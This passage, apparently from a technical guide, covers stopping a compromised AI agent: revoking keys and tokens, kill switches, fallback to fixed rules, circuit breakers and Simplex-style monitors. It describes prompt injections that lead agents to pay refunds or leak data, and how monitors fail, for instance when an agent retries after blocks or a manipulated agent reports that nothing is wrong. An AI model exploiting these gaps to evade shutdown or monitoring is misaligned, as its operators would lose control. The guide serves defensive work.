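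At the gateway, the engineer redirects new requests to the fixed rules that stand in for the model. Answers already in progress may continue, so the engineer has to close their connections separately.

Closing the gateway blocks only the requests that pass through it. A nightly reporting job may use the model's own address instead, and a developer may have kept a key for testing. Agents are a bigger problem. An agent's software runs in a loop, repeatedly requesting an instruction from the model and carrying it out with a tool. Closing the gateway stops the loop at the next request, unless the requests go straight to the model. Even after the loop stops, a script that the agent has already started may keep running, because it no longer needs the model. For example, a script that sends emails will continue until it reaches the end of its list.

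The engineer therefore revokes both the keys that callers use to reach the model and the keys and tokens that the agent uses to reach the order database, the mail server and the payment service. Commercial kill switches mainly block the agent's credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that blocks any credentials the agent needs to achieve its goals.

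Revoking an access token may not take effect immediately, because many services accept a token if its digital signature is valid, without asking the issuer whether it has been cancelled. A one-hour token issued at 13:55 then works until 14:55, even if the issuer has cancelled it. To stop it sooner, each service has to refuse it separately, or the operator has to replace the signing key, which logs everyone else out too. Five-minute tokens make the problem much smaller. The engineer also has to cancel the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that software exchanges for new access tokens, or the agent can get another one.

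Next, the engineer blocks outgoing connections from the machines that run the agent but keeps open the paths for logs and staff commands. This is quick if all the agent's traffic already goes through a single monitored exit, as the three agencies recommend.

The engineer next checks queues and scheduled jobs. Forty refunds from before 14:00 may still be waiting in the payment queue. The engineer freezes the queue instead of emptying it, because some refunds are genuine and all are evidence. The agent may also have scheduled a task for midnight or created a rule that forwards incoming mail. The agencies advise operators to map such persistence mechanisms, which let activity survive a restart, before any incident.

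An agent may also have handed work to other agents. Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* describes a chain in which one agent calls a second, which calls a third, and each inherits the permissions of the one before. Stopping the first may leave the others running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contract terms for AI agents under which revoking a credential would also invalidate every credential derived from it, all the way down the chain. That works only if the services that accept those credentials check where they came from. A sub-agent with a separately issued key would keep its access. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) sets the goal as quiescence, a state in which no work is still in progress, which is a stricter test than whether the first agent has stopped.

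Disconnecting the model will probably interrupt some actions halfway. For example, to complete a refund, the payment service sends the money and the shop's database marks the order as refunded. If the model is disconnected between these steps, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded, so the next person to handle it may send the money again. Staff can cancel the refunds that never started and record the ones that finished. If they don't know whether a refund went through, they have to check with the payment service before doing anything else. Giving each refund a unique number makes this much easier, because the service can reject a repeat.

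Finally, someone tests the disconnection from outside the company's network by trying old keys against every address the model has had, including those of test versions and regional copies. An internal dashboard is not enough, since it may cover only the servers its designers knew about. The payment service's log will show any further calls under the assistant's identity, and computing costs should fall if the model has stopped. Staff have to keep watching for longer than the longest token lifetime and the longest gap between scheduled jobs, which means more than a week if the agent had a weekly report to run.

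### Controls that must already exist

Hardly any of this can be improvised during an incident, so the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA begin with preparation. They include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, allowing it to contact only listed addresses where possible, and building mechanisms to block, contain or terminate its activity rapidly. The agencies also recommend a written control policy that defines responses to specific scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces the policy automatically. Operators should test the controls before deployment, using both people and AI systems as mock attackers, and run drills.

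The practices don't cover injected prompts, but the technical controls are still useful against them. For example, a block on payments works the same way whether or not the agent was following a planted instruction.

Other recommendations need adapting for an ordinary operator. The agencies favour single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that are discarded after one task. Discarding the machine stops an agent quickly but also destroys the evidence, so the shutdown script should save a copy first. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance calls for "shut down policies" and for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Such involvement makes sense for a laboratory with a costly training run. For a shop's refunds, executives can approve the policy in advance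 and leave the engineer to carry it out. The seventh practice, to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes, applies to both.

The kill switch must be out of the agent's reach. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes it as a control plane outside the model's reasoning loop, so the agent cannot ignore or disable it. Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly calls for an isolated control interface with higher privileges than the system it controls. Some suppliers are moving this control into hardware. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's Sentry design monitors agents from outside the computer that runs them, and NVIDIA states that it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. A more ordinary danger is that the switch depends on something the engineer has just turned off, such as the company's login system.

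### What a cut cannot undo

After the model is disconnected, an attacker still has any data and weights already taken and any passwords the agent leaked. If the attacker has the key to the shop's mail server, that key keeps working until staff change it on the server.

Disconnecting the model also doesn't undo what it has already done. Customers keep the refunds they have received and the emails they have read. The legal status of some actions may be unclear, for example if the agent placed an order with a supplier just before it was disconnected. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the revocation terms settle the status of what the agent did before revocation was triggered and of anything it attempts afterwards, but a supplier who never agreed to those terms might dispute that.

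Copies of the model beyond the operator's servers continue to run. A model on a customer's phone or in a factory machine stops only when the device receives an instruction to stop, and an offline device will not receive it. For the most powerful models, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid licence, which could in principle disable a stolen copy. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that the think tank considers them too weak to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The scheme would also require countries with access to such chips to cooperate, so an ordinary operator cannot count on it.

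Operators can make more actions reversible. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes the guidance's advice to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". If the shop held every refund for an hour before paying it, staff who needed 11 minutes to contain the incident could cancel all 330. Honest customers would get their money an hour later, which few would notice. A ten-minute delay on outgoing emails would work the same way, but nothing similar is possible for a live conversation.

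### What the provider and the customer can each cut

When a company rents its model, neither side controls everything that needs disconnecting.

| Part of the system | The model's provider | The customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers that run the model | Can stop them for everyone | Can only stop sending requests |
| The customer's account | Can suspend it | Can revoke its own keys |
| The agent's tools and databases | Can cut those it hosts | Can revoke access to its own |
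| Retrieved documents and memory | Can block those it stores | Can quarantine its own, and delete others if the provider allows it |
| Copies of prompts and answers | Can delete those it keeps | Can ask for deletion |

If the provider suspends the shop's account, the assistant stops getting new answers but keeps its access to the payment service. If the agent has started a script on the shop's own server, only the shop can stop that script. When the provider runs the whole agent on its own servers and the shop has only given it access to a mailbox, the shop can withdraw that access in its mail settings. However, it has to ask the provider to pause the agent or copy its memory for evidence.

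Customers should also check what their own switch does. Deleting an assistant from a dashboard may only hide it, leaving its tokens valid at the services it was connected to. Revoking access at each of those services is safer, but requires a list of them made beforehand.

### Do kill switches contain incidents?

In the opinion piece *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) writes, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives reasons to doubt both kill switches and rollbacks. A kill switch that acts on certain triggers works only if someone foresees them, which is often impossible for agents in new situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

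The point about triggers is right for a fully automatic switch but is weaker if a person can also operate it, because an engineer who sees strange refunds can stop them even if nobody predicted the cause. Irreversible actions are a more serious problem, but they affect every form of containment, since a narrow measure cannot recall an email either. The better argument against relying on a kill switch is that one control rarely reaches every token, queue and sub-agent, and staff may stop looking once they have pressed it. TechTarget also notes that kill switches can disrupt legitimate work, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

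Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes control "at the smallest possible unit", meaning that staff would isolate a single data source, outside service, agent function or memory write and leave the rest running. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an attacker edits a call centre's list of standard answers so that the AI promises every customer free returns. An unprepared company is flooded with returns, cannot find the cause and suspends its AI, while a prepared one detects the edit, switches to a backup list and carries on.

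Everything depends on finding the right unit, which is why the institute pairs controllability with observability. It calls a system that staff can neither observe nor control "unmanaged", and one that they can observe but not control a case of "limited control". Staff need both abilities to make a narrow cut safely. The trade-off can be written as a rule. Suppose a narrow cut has probability q of hitting the actual cause and a wide cut is certain to. The wide cut is better when

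(1 − q) × H > D_w − D_n

where H is the harm that continues if the narrow cut misses, and D_w and D_n are the disruption from the wide and the narrow cut. Say the shop would lose $20,000 an hour if the narrow cut missed, while a full disconnection costs $5,000 an hour and disabling one data source costs $500. The shop should then disconnect everything unless it is at least 77.5% sure that it has found the source. Better records raise q, and so make narrow cuts the right choice more often. With poor records, the total shutdown that the institute regards as excessive can be perfectly sensible.

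The institute's scheme is a concept, and its scenarios illustrate it rather than test it. The scheme relies on a detailed record of the system's components and a register of prepared containment measures. An AI "incident judge" would use these to infer the cause and choose the smallest sufficient measure. In one scenario, it contains the incident before any person intervenes. But if it misidentified the cause, it would contain the wrong part of the system, and the attack would continue while everyone believed it was over.

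### Letting the agent contain its own incidents

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built and tested a simpler form of automatic, narrow containment, in which an agent responds to its own incidents. Developers write rules in plain language, each with a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes what counts as an incident, and a remedy that specifies the response. For example, one rule applies whenever a household robot pours a liquid. If the liquid has landed on an electrical appliance, the robot must switch the appliance off and clean up.

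After each tool use, the agent checks the situation against the relevant rules. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule, called a guardrail, to block similar future plans before the agent acts on them.

Xiao and colleagues tried this on three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot, and one used a web browser. They gave the agents tasks designed to cause harm and counted only those in which harm actually occurred. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

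| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 that were open to repair |
| Household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) |
| Web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) |

Xiao and colleagues treated 18 of the code agent's 25 categories of incident as beyond repair, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. Those 18 categories account for 445 of the 567 incidents. AIR checks after each action, so in those cases it can only try to prevent a repetition.

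The written remedies helped. When Xiao and colleagues removed them and left the agent to work out its own repair, success fell from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. The guardrails helped too. When the code agent repeated the same 100 tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. This shows that AIR prevents repeat incidents, but it is much weaker evidence that AIR stops unfamiliar attacks.

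Detection took about 7 to 12 seconds and repair 11 to 26 seconds, far quicker than waking an engineer. The drawback was that harmless tasks took 40% to 44% longer for the two agents on which Xiao and colleagues measured the slowdown.

Results in practice are likely to be worse. The developers wrote the rules from the test sets' own descriptions of each risk, which real attackers do not supply. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the code agent's detection rate fell to 85%. The study compared AIR only with reduced versions of itself, because Xiao and colleagues knew of no other system for this purpose. They found no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, which would be far too high for a busy chatbot. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for other reasons, so in many of them it may never have reached the steps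 where a false alarm was likely.

When a model has been manipulated, AIR's main weakness is that the agent judges itself. A planted instruction that can make an agent send data to a stranger might also make it report that nothing is wrong. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing doubtful cases to people or to a second check. An operator could have a separate model do all the checking, but that model would still need to see what the agent had read and done, so the planted instruction could reach it too.

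## Why fall back to fixed rules instead of another model, people or a full stop?

A language model that replaces a manipulated one will read the same emails, web pages and documents, and may follow the same planted instruction. Fixed rules will not, because they never treat text as instructions. A refund rule compares a few fields, such as the amount and the delivery date, with values that staff chose in advance. If a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to pay $500, it has no effect because the rule does not check the message.

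Fixed rules have their clearest advantage after a prompt injection. They can also help after poisoning, copying or a supplier's failure, depending on how staff wrote them and which data the rules use.

### What rules offer, and where they fail

Ordinary software can also treat text as commands. If a programmer pastes a customer's words straight into a database query, an attacker can write words that the database will run as commands. Programmers have known for decades that they can prevent this by sending the query and the customer's words separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate commands from other text.

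Rules have no weights or training data, so the data that poisoned a model does not affect them directly, but it can still affect them through the people who set their limits. If a bank chooses limits that make the rules agree with 95% of the model's past decisions, and fraudsters had trained the model to approve payments to one type of merchant, the rules will probably approve those payments too. Setting the limits from payments that cardholders later disputed is safer, although those records don't include payments the model refused.

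Corrupted data is a bigger problem, since rules can act on it as easily as a model can. In the call-centre scenario from Japan's AI Safety Institute, an attacker edits the list of standard answers. A fixed menu using the same list would also display the promise of free returns. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, describes a similar chain of errors in a power grid, where an assistant draws on a compromised document and other automated tools reuse the wrong information. The fallback therefore needs either its own copy of the few facts it uses, saved before the incident, or data that the compromised system had no permission to change.

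Rules give the same answer to the same input, so staff can test them beforehand and reproduce any error. This is an advantage over a language model, but little advantage over a typical fraud-scoring model, which is also consistent. Consistency also helps attackers. If a bank holds every payment above a fixed limit, and that limit is under $1,024, a fraudster can find it to the dollar with ten test payments by halving the range each time.

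The best rules guarantee a limit on the loss even if the attacker knows them, which a model's score alone does not. With a cap of $1,000 per card per day, 200 stolen cards can cost the bank at most $200,000 a day, however the fraudster splits the payments.

An auditor can read 20 rules in a few minutes, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Predicting how the rules act together is harder, because twenty yes-or-no conditions have just over a million possible combinations, and some of them will surprise the people who wrote the rules. That is a reason to keep the list of fallback rules short, even if the bank's older rule system has thousands of entries.

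Rules also need so little computing that they can run on the operator's own machines after staff have cut off the supplier or isolated part of the network. They lose this advantage if they are part of the supplier's product. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote for operators of critical infrastructure, advises buyers to ask whether a product can work without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to specify when they can switch off its AI features.

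### An earlier version of the model

Going back to an earlier version of the model keeps most of the service running. It works if the latest release introduced the fault, for example through tampered weights or a bad change to the system prompt. It rarely helps against prompt injection, and it gives an attacker who is copying the model more answers to train on.

Poisoned data may affect many versions of a model. Suppose a shop retrains its recommendation model on the first of each month, and an attacker starts adding fake reviews in mid-March. If staff notice in mid-September, the six versions from April to September all contain fake reviews in their training data. The March version is clean but more than six months out of date.

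The preliminary NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem. These checks take time, so an earlier version may not be a reliable replacement in the first hour unless staff already know when the trouble began.

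### A different model

A model from another supplier may share a compromised component with the model it replaces. Thapa and colleagues count data sources, weights, document collections, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels as parts of an AI system's supply chain. A compromise of any shared part can create "common-mode risk", their term for the risk that seemingly separate organisations fail together. Two models in one company may also fail together if both derive from the same openly published model or search the same poisoned documents.

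Even models that share none of these parts can be vulnerable to the same attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports on a 2025 competition in which participants sent 1.8 million prompt injections to 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to manipulate, so an operator cannot assume that a stronger model is a safe replacement. The researchers compared models using especially effective attacks, and newer models have since replaced those they tested, so ordinary attacks may transfer less often between current models.

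A low transfer rate may still not be enough. If each planted text has a probability t of working on the second model, and the attacker has planted n of them, the probability that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

If each attack text has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 92%. This assumes that the texts succeed or fail independently, and the chance would be lower if they were near-copies of each other. An operator can run the captured attack against the second model before switching to it. If the attack works, that model is ruled out, but if it fails, other wordings might still work.

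Predictive models have the same weakness. Researchers have known for more than a decade that an image crafted to fool one classifier often fools a separately trained one. Two fraud-scoring models trained on the same bank's payments have probably learned many of the same patterns and will miss many of the same frauds.

### Human staff

People can handle requests that nobody foresaw, and may notice that something is wrong. They do not carry out every instruction they read, although fraudsters sometimes deceive them. But people often rely on the same information as the model. In the power-grid scenario from Thapa and colleagues, an operator who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts the assistant's unsafe advice because it appears to follow normal procedure. If responders disconnect only the model, staff who consult the same compromised manual could reach the same conclusion.

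The other difficulty with falling back to people is the volume of work. American Banker's opinion piece *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* puts interactions with Erica, Bank of America's virtual assistant, at more than 58 million a month. If one in 20 of those needed a person for five minutes, the bank would need about 1,600 full-time staff. According to the piece, banks probably could not run their manual procedures at scale with the people and skills they now have, and they have cut back older manual and rule-based procedures as they built their work around AI. The rules a bank planned to fall back on may therefore no longer exist.

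CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other sources, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. An engineer can go and listen to a generator, but someone who reviews payments can check independently only by phoning the cardholder.

### Stored answers, defaults and a full stop

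A cached answer is one that the model gave earlier and the operator stored. Cached answers suit content that changes slowly, such as product descriptions or translations of a help page. Staff must discard any answer stored after the attack began, and must never show one customer an answer written for another.

A default is the shortest possible rule, giving the same answer in every case, such as "approve" or "hold". It is usually a bad rule for payments because approving everything encourages fraud and holding everything amounts to a full stop for customers.

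A full stop leaves the attacker no service to manipulate. It is the right choice when stopping is itself safe, and O'Brien and colleagues mention the emergency stops in elevators and nuclear power plants. They also warn that shutting down a widely used model could cause deaths or serious economic harm in some industries. An attacker may even want a shutdown. If a hospital's playbook calls for a full stop after a single planted document, a vandal can easily shut down its triage system.

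The table compares the options according to whether each would remain trustworthy in a given incident.

| Stand-in | Prompt injection | Poisoned training data | Corrupted database or documents | Supplier cut off | Copying through queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes, unless staff tuned them on the model's outputs | Only with a separate clean copy | Yes, on the operator's own machines | Yes |
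| Earlier version | Rarely | Only if it predates the poison | No | Only if the operator holds the files | No |
| Different model | Sometimes | Usually, if the two share no data | No | Yes, with a separate supplier and cloud | No, the attacker can copy the second model |
| Human staff | Yes, though people can be deceived | Yes | Sometimes, if they notice the error | Yes, if they can work without the supplier's tools | Yes |
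| Stored answers | Yes, if older than the attack | Yes, if older than the poison | Yes, if older than the corruption | Yes, with local storage | Mostly, since only stored answers get out |
| Full stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fixed rules are the only option that keeps much of a high-volume service running during most of these incidents. They work poorly for unusual cases, which people handle well, so a sensible fallback often combines the two.

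### Rules in four services

For fraud scoring, the rules can be limits on amount and frequency. A bank might refuse any card that its owner has reported stolen, hold a payment above $500 from a new device, hold the sixth payment within ten minutes, and block a card once its payments reach $1,000 in a day. It would approve everything else. These rules need only the card number, amount, time and device, which the payment system records before any model scores the payment. A fraudster who stays under the other limits will get through, so the daily cap is the main limit on losses.

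An online shop can replace personal recommendations with a popularity list, such as the 20 products that the most customers bought last month, leaving out anything that has sold out or has an age limit. If the attack used fake reviews, the list should be based on purchases, not ratings. A frozen list is safer than a live one, because an attacker could push a product onto a live list with a few hundred cheap orders. Every visitor sees the same list, so it cannot reveal what a particular customer has viewed.

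Menus and forms can replace a customer-service chatbot. The customer chooses "Where is my order?" and the website shows the delivery status in a prepared sentence. The customer's login determines which orders appear, so customers can't bring up someone else's orders through clever wording. But if faulty database permissions caused the original leak, the menu could leak the same data, so staff should leave out order lookups until they have fixed the permissions.

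Questions the menus don't cover go into a form for staff to answer. An instruction hidden in the form does nothing while the fixed rules are running, but it could manipulate the model later if the shop reconnects the model and gives it the backlog to work through.

The rules for an agent that issues refunds can combine a fixed cap with a human queue. For example, the shop could automatically pay refunds of $30 or less on orders less than 30 days old, to the card used for the purchase. It should check with the payment service whether the customer has already had a refund, because the agent may have altered the shop's own records. Any request that fails these checks waits for a person.

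A daily total of $2,000 limits what an attacker could still take. If claims came in as fast as the shop's manipulated assistant was paying them in the earlier example, one every two seconds, the allowance would run out after 66 refunds, in just over two minutes. The shop would lose $1,980 instead of $16,500. Honest customers would then have to wait in the queue, so the attacker could still disrupt the service.

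### Writing and coding

Rules work in these services because staff can list the possible outcomes in advance. They can't do that for a service that writes speeches or repairs programs, because they would have to foresee each request and prepare the answer.

Parts of such a service can keep working. A writing tool can still offer its templates for common letters, its spelling checker and the customer's earlier drafts. Programmers can still use their editor, the compiler (which turns code into a runnable program and reports many errors) and automated tests, none of which needs a language model. New requests can wait in a queue with the urgent ones first. If an agent was halfway through a coding task, a programmer can take over its unfinished changes, but should check them line by line if someone may have manipulated the agent.

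When fixed rules aren't enough, a second language model with very limited powers may be the best stand-in. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for a system with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems and human approval for important steps. A writing model with no access to email, customer records or the web could still produce bad or misleading text if the planted instruction reached it, but it couldn't send money or look up a customer. An attack that also worked on the second model would therefore be much less dangerous, but everything the original agent did beyond writing would be lost.

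### What official guidance recommends

Recent guidance rarely specifies fixed rules as the fallback. These examples mostly point to manual work, another version of the model or an unspecified backup.

| Source | Status | Fallback or recovery, in its own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA | Voluntary guidance, December 2025 | "revert to traditional automation or manual" |
| Megas and colleagues | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | "roll back to older versions of the software system" |
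| AI Safety Institute | Concept, January 2026 | "an alternate version of a tampered model or an alternative model" |
| Reserve Bank of India | Draft, June 2026 | "manual interventions, substitution, or back-up arrangements" |

CISA comes closest to recommending rules, since "traditional automation" includes fixed logic such as a controller that opens a valve at a set pressure. It asks operators to set thresholds for "defaulting back to non-AI systems", for example when the AI's outputs are no longer accurate or safe enough. It also asks them to add steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their safety and incident response procedures.

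CISA also advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. If an operator follows that advice, the fixed logic is already running and the AI only makes suggestions, so falling back means ignoring those suggestions. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed an earlier model, non-AI software and human operators as fallbacks, but wrote that in cases such as nuclear weapons, relying on a fallback could be riskier than limiting the AI's role from the start.

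In their draft, Megas and colleagues describe recovery as anything from restoring data to rolling back the software or, in the hardest cases, retraining the model. An operator still needs a way to serve customers while these repairs are under way. For AI used in cyber defence, they also recommend quickly disabling a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges.

Japan's AI Safety Institute prefers to keep as much of the AI running as possible. In one of its scenarios, a planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods without authorisation. The unprepared company cuts back its use of AI and returns to "human-operated conventional systems", which the institute presents as the bad outcome. CISA treats much the same step as a safeguard. They disagree partly because they are considering different systems. A power station usually has proven control logic to return to,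 while a company that built its planning around an agent may have nothing comparable. CISA's approach seems safer for the first hours of an incident, because the institute's depends on finding the compromised part quickly.

Singapore's central bank leaves more of the choice to financial firms. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the bank expects firms to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, including those from third-party AI, but lets them tailor their methods to their own risks. The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and firms may phase them in.

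The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft for public consultation, calls for continuity plans that cover a model's failure or unavailability, and for ways to override or deactivate AI models, "including kill-switch arrangements". Under the draft, customers using a chatbot should be able to switch to a person on request. Banks should also consider their dependence on a small number of model providers, which is relevant if the fallback is a second model. The draft's record-keeping rules allow for the possibility that a retired model may still serve as a backup.

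The draft's unusually wide definition of a model includes "decision-based rules" that materially affect a bank's decisions, whether or not the bank regards them as a model. Even a spreadsheet that sets loan prices counts. Fixed rules that approve or hold payments would almost certainly count too. A bank following the draft would therefore have to write them before an incident, because it would need to list them in its inventory and have someone independent validate them before use. If the bank rated them high-risk, a board committee would also have to approve them.

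## How is the switch to the rules built and tested?

A bank or shop needs software that sends requests to its fallback rules when staff disconnect the model. Engineers can borrow from two older designs. Web services use circuit breakers to cut off a component that has stopped working. Control engineers use the Simplex architecture, which lets an unproven controller steer a machine only while a simpler one could still take over safely. Both designs need changes before they suit a model that someone is manipulating.

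### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker sits between a component and the software that calls it, and counts failures such as errors and late answers. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for software architects, describes three states. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that the connection works. With a model and a set of rules behind the breaker, the states look like this:

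| State | Where requests go | What ends the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | To the model | Too many failures within a set period open the breaker |
| Open | To the rules | A timer runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few to the model, the rest to the rules | A run of successes closes the breaker; one failure reopens it |

In the basic circuit breaker pattern, callers get an error message while the breaker is open. Microsoft notes that an application can call an alternative operation instead, which here would be the fixed rules.

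With the settings Microsoft (2025) describes for its developer tools, the circuit breaker opens when at least 100 requests arrive within 30 seconds and 10% of them fail. It tries the component again after five seconds.

The test for closing the breaker is stricter than the test for opening it because a trial of a few requests is weak evidence. Suppose a model still fails on 10% of requests. If the breaker closes when at least nine of ten trial requests succeed, it will close 74% of the time and probably open again soon afterwards. If 20 requests in a row have to succeed, the same model passes only 12% of the time, while a recovered model that fails once in a thousand requests passes 98% of the time. Without the stricter test, a shop's customers could be moved back and forth between a chatbot and a menu every few seconds, which is probably worse than either one alone. Microsoft also suggests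 lengthening the timer after each failed trial, from a few seconds to several minutes.

### When the trigger is a security alert

A manipulated model usually answers on time and in the right format, so the breaker counts no failures and stays closed throughout the attack. If an engineer opens the breaker by hand, its timer will run out five seconds later and it will send the model a few trial requests. The model will answer them normally, and the breaker will reconnect the assistant even though it was paying refunds to strangers a minute earlier. Checking the content of the trial answers would help only a little, because a poisoned document has no effect until a request leads the model to read it.

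A security alert therefore has to put the breaker into a state that no timer can end. Common software libraries already include such a state, called "isolated" in Polly (for Microsoft's .NET platform) and "forced open" in Resilience4j (for Java). In both, the breaker blocks every request until someone resets it. The playbook has to specify who may reset it and what they must check first.

A Resilience4j breaker records no metrics while it is forced open, so the gateway needs its own log of the requests that arrive during the incident. The library also keeps the breaker's state in memory, so if a gateway server restarts or the operator adds another, that server may start with its breaker closed and send requests to the model. The operator can prevent this by storing the alert in one place that every gateway server reads. Polly has an option to start a breaker in the isolated state, which a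 restarted server can use if it finds an alert in force.

The ordinary breaker is still useful for ordinary faults. The simplest design keeps the two controls separate and sends a request to the model only if both allow it.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the reasoning behind Simplex in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting problem. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot prove correct and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any item. A small verified program then checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it.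 The result is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

Nobody can check a command to an aircraft in the same way, because it may be impossible to tell whether the command is correct when the controller issues it. Sha's monitor instead rejects a command if it might take the aircraft out of the region in which the simple controller can keep it stable. It lets all other commands through, even wrong ones. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight software is complex, and its secondary controller is based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under its main software, the 777 is supposed to stay within the limits that the older control laws can handle.

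Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the condition formally. Let x be the system's current state, u the action that the capable controller proposes, and η the time until the next decision. U is the set of unsafe states. R is the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the simple controller can take over and keep the system safe from then on. The monitor must switch to the simple controller if

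Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅ or Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R

Here Reach≤η(x, u) is the set of states the system could pass through before the next decision, and Reach=η(x, u) is the set of states it could be in at that decision. The monitor switches if the proposed action could make the system unsafe before the next decision, or could leave it in a state from which the simple controller can no longer keep it safe. Under this rule, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe, because at every decision either the proposed action keeps it recoverable or the simple controller takes over while it is still recoverable.

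Damare and colleagues applied this to the control of a small power grid, with a neural network regulating the voltage and a conventional controller as the backup. In simulation, the grid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. They switch back to the network only when the safety margin is large enough to last for several more steps at its current rate of change. The proof of safety does not depend on this condition. Like the run of successes that a circuit breaker requires, it is meant to prevent frequent switching. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes another way to prevent frequent switching, which is to keep the simple controller in charge for a minimum time.

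The same reasoning works for money. Suppose a shop wants never to pay more than $10,000 in refunds a day, and its fallback rules may pay up to $2,000 a day. A state is recoverable if the shop has paid at most $8,000 so far that day, because the rules can then pay their full $2,000 without breaking the limit. If the total is $7,970 and the model proposes a $50 refund, the monitor blocks the refund and switches to the rules. The shop stays within its limit whatever the model does, although thieves may receive much of the money.

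*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex requires only that the simple controller can maintain or recover safety. It doesn't have to match the capable controller, so a menu can stand in for a chatbot even though it can do far less.

### When nobody can define a safe region

The guarantee weakens for a chatbot because nobody can write down U or R. Whether a medical answer is dangerous depends on what it means and who reads it, which can't be expressed as a formula. A chatbot also has no safety margin to monitor. The voltage in a power grid moves towards its limit, which gives the monitor time to act, but a sentence that reveals a customer's address does harm as soon as a stranger reads it.

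The monitor then has to be a filter or another model that judges each answer, and it will sometimes be wrong. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such safety methods to language-model agents as an open question. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that agents make to cloud systems. The gate enforces its procedure strictly, but the judgement of whether a change is safe remains probabilistic.

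The filter's errors can also add up. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly passes 5% of harmful actions. If an agent can propose another action after each refusal, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmful one gets through grows with each attempt, as it does with repeated attacks on a second model, and reaches 40% after ten. This can happen without an attacker, because agents routinely try again when something blocks them.

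Wan and colleagues prove that the remedy is to define the set of allowed actions without relying on the model's descriptions of them. For example, the gateway could list the orders that a customer has paid for and returned but the shop has not yet refunded, with the amount due for each. The model may then choose only from this list. If everything on the list is acceptable, the number of attempts makes no difference. The guarantee also requires that the model have no other route to the payment service. No such list exists for free text, so a chatbot operator has to use a weaker safeguard, such as sending a request to the rules after the first refusal.

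Even a well-designed monitor is limited by the evidence it has. Wan and colleagues show that if two situations require opposite decisions, then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

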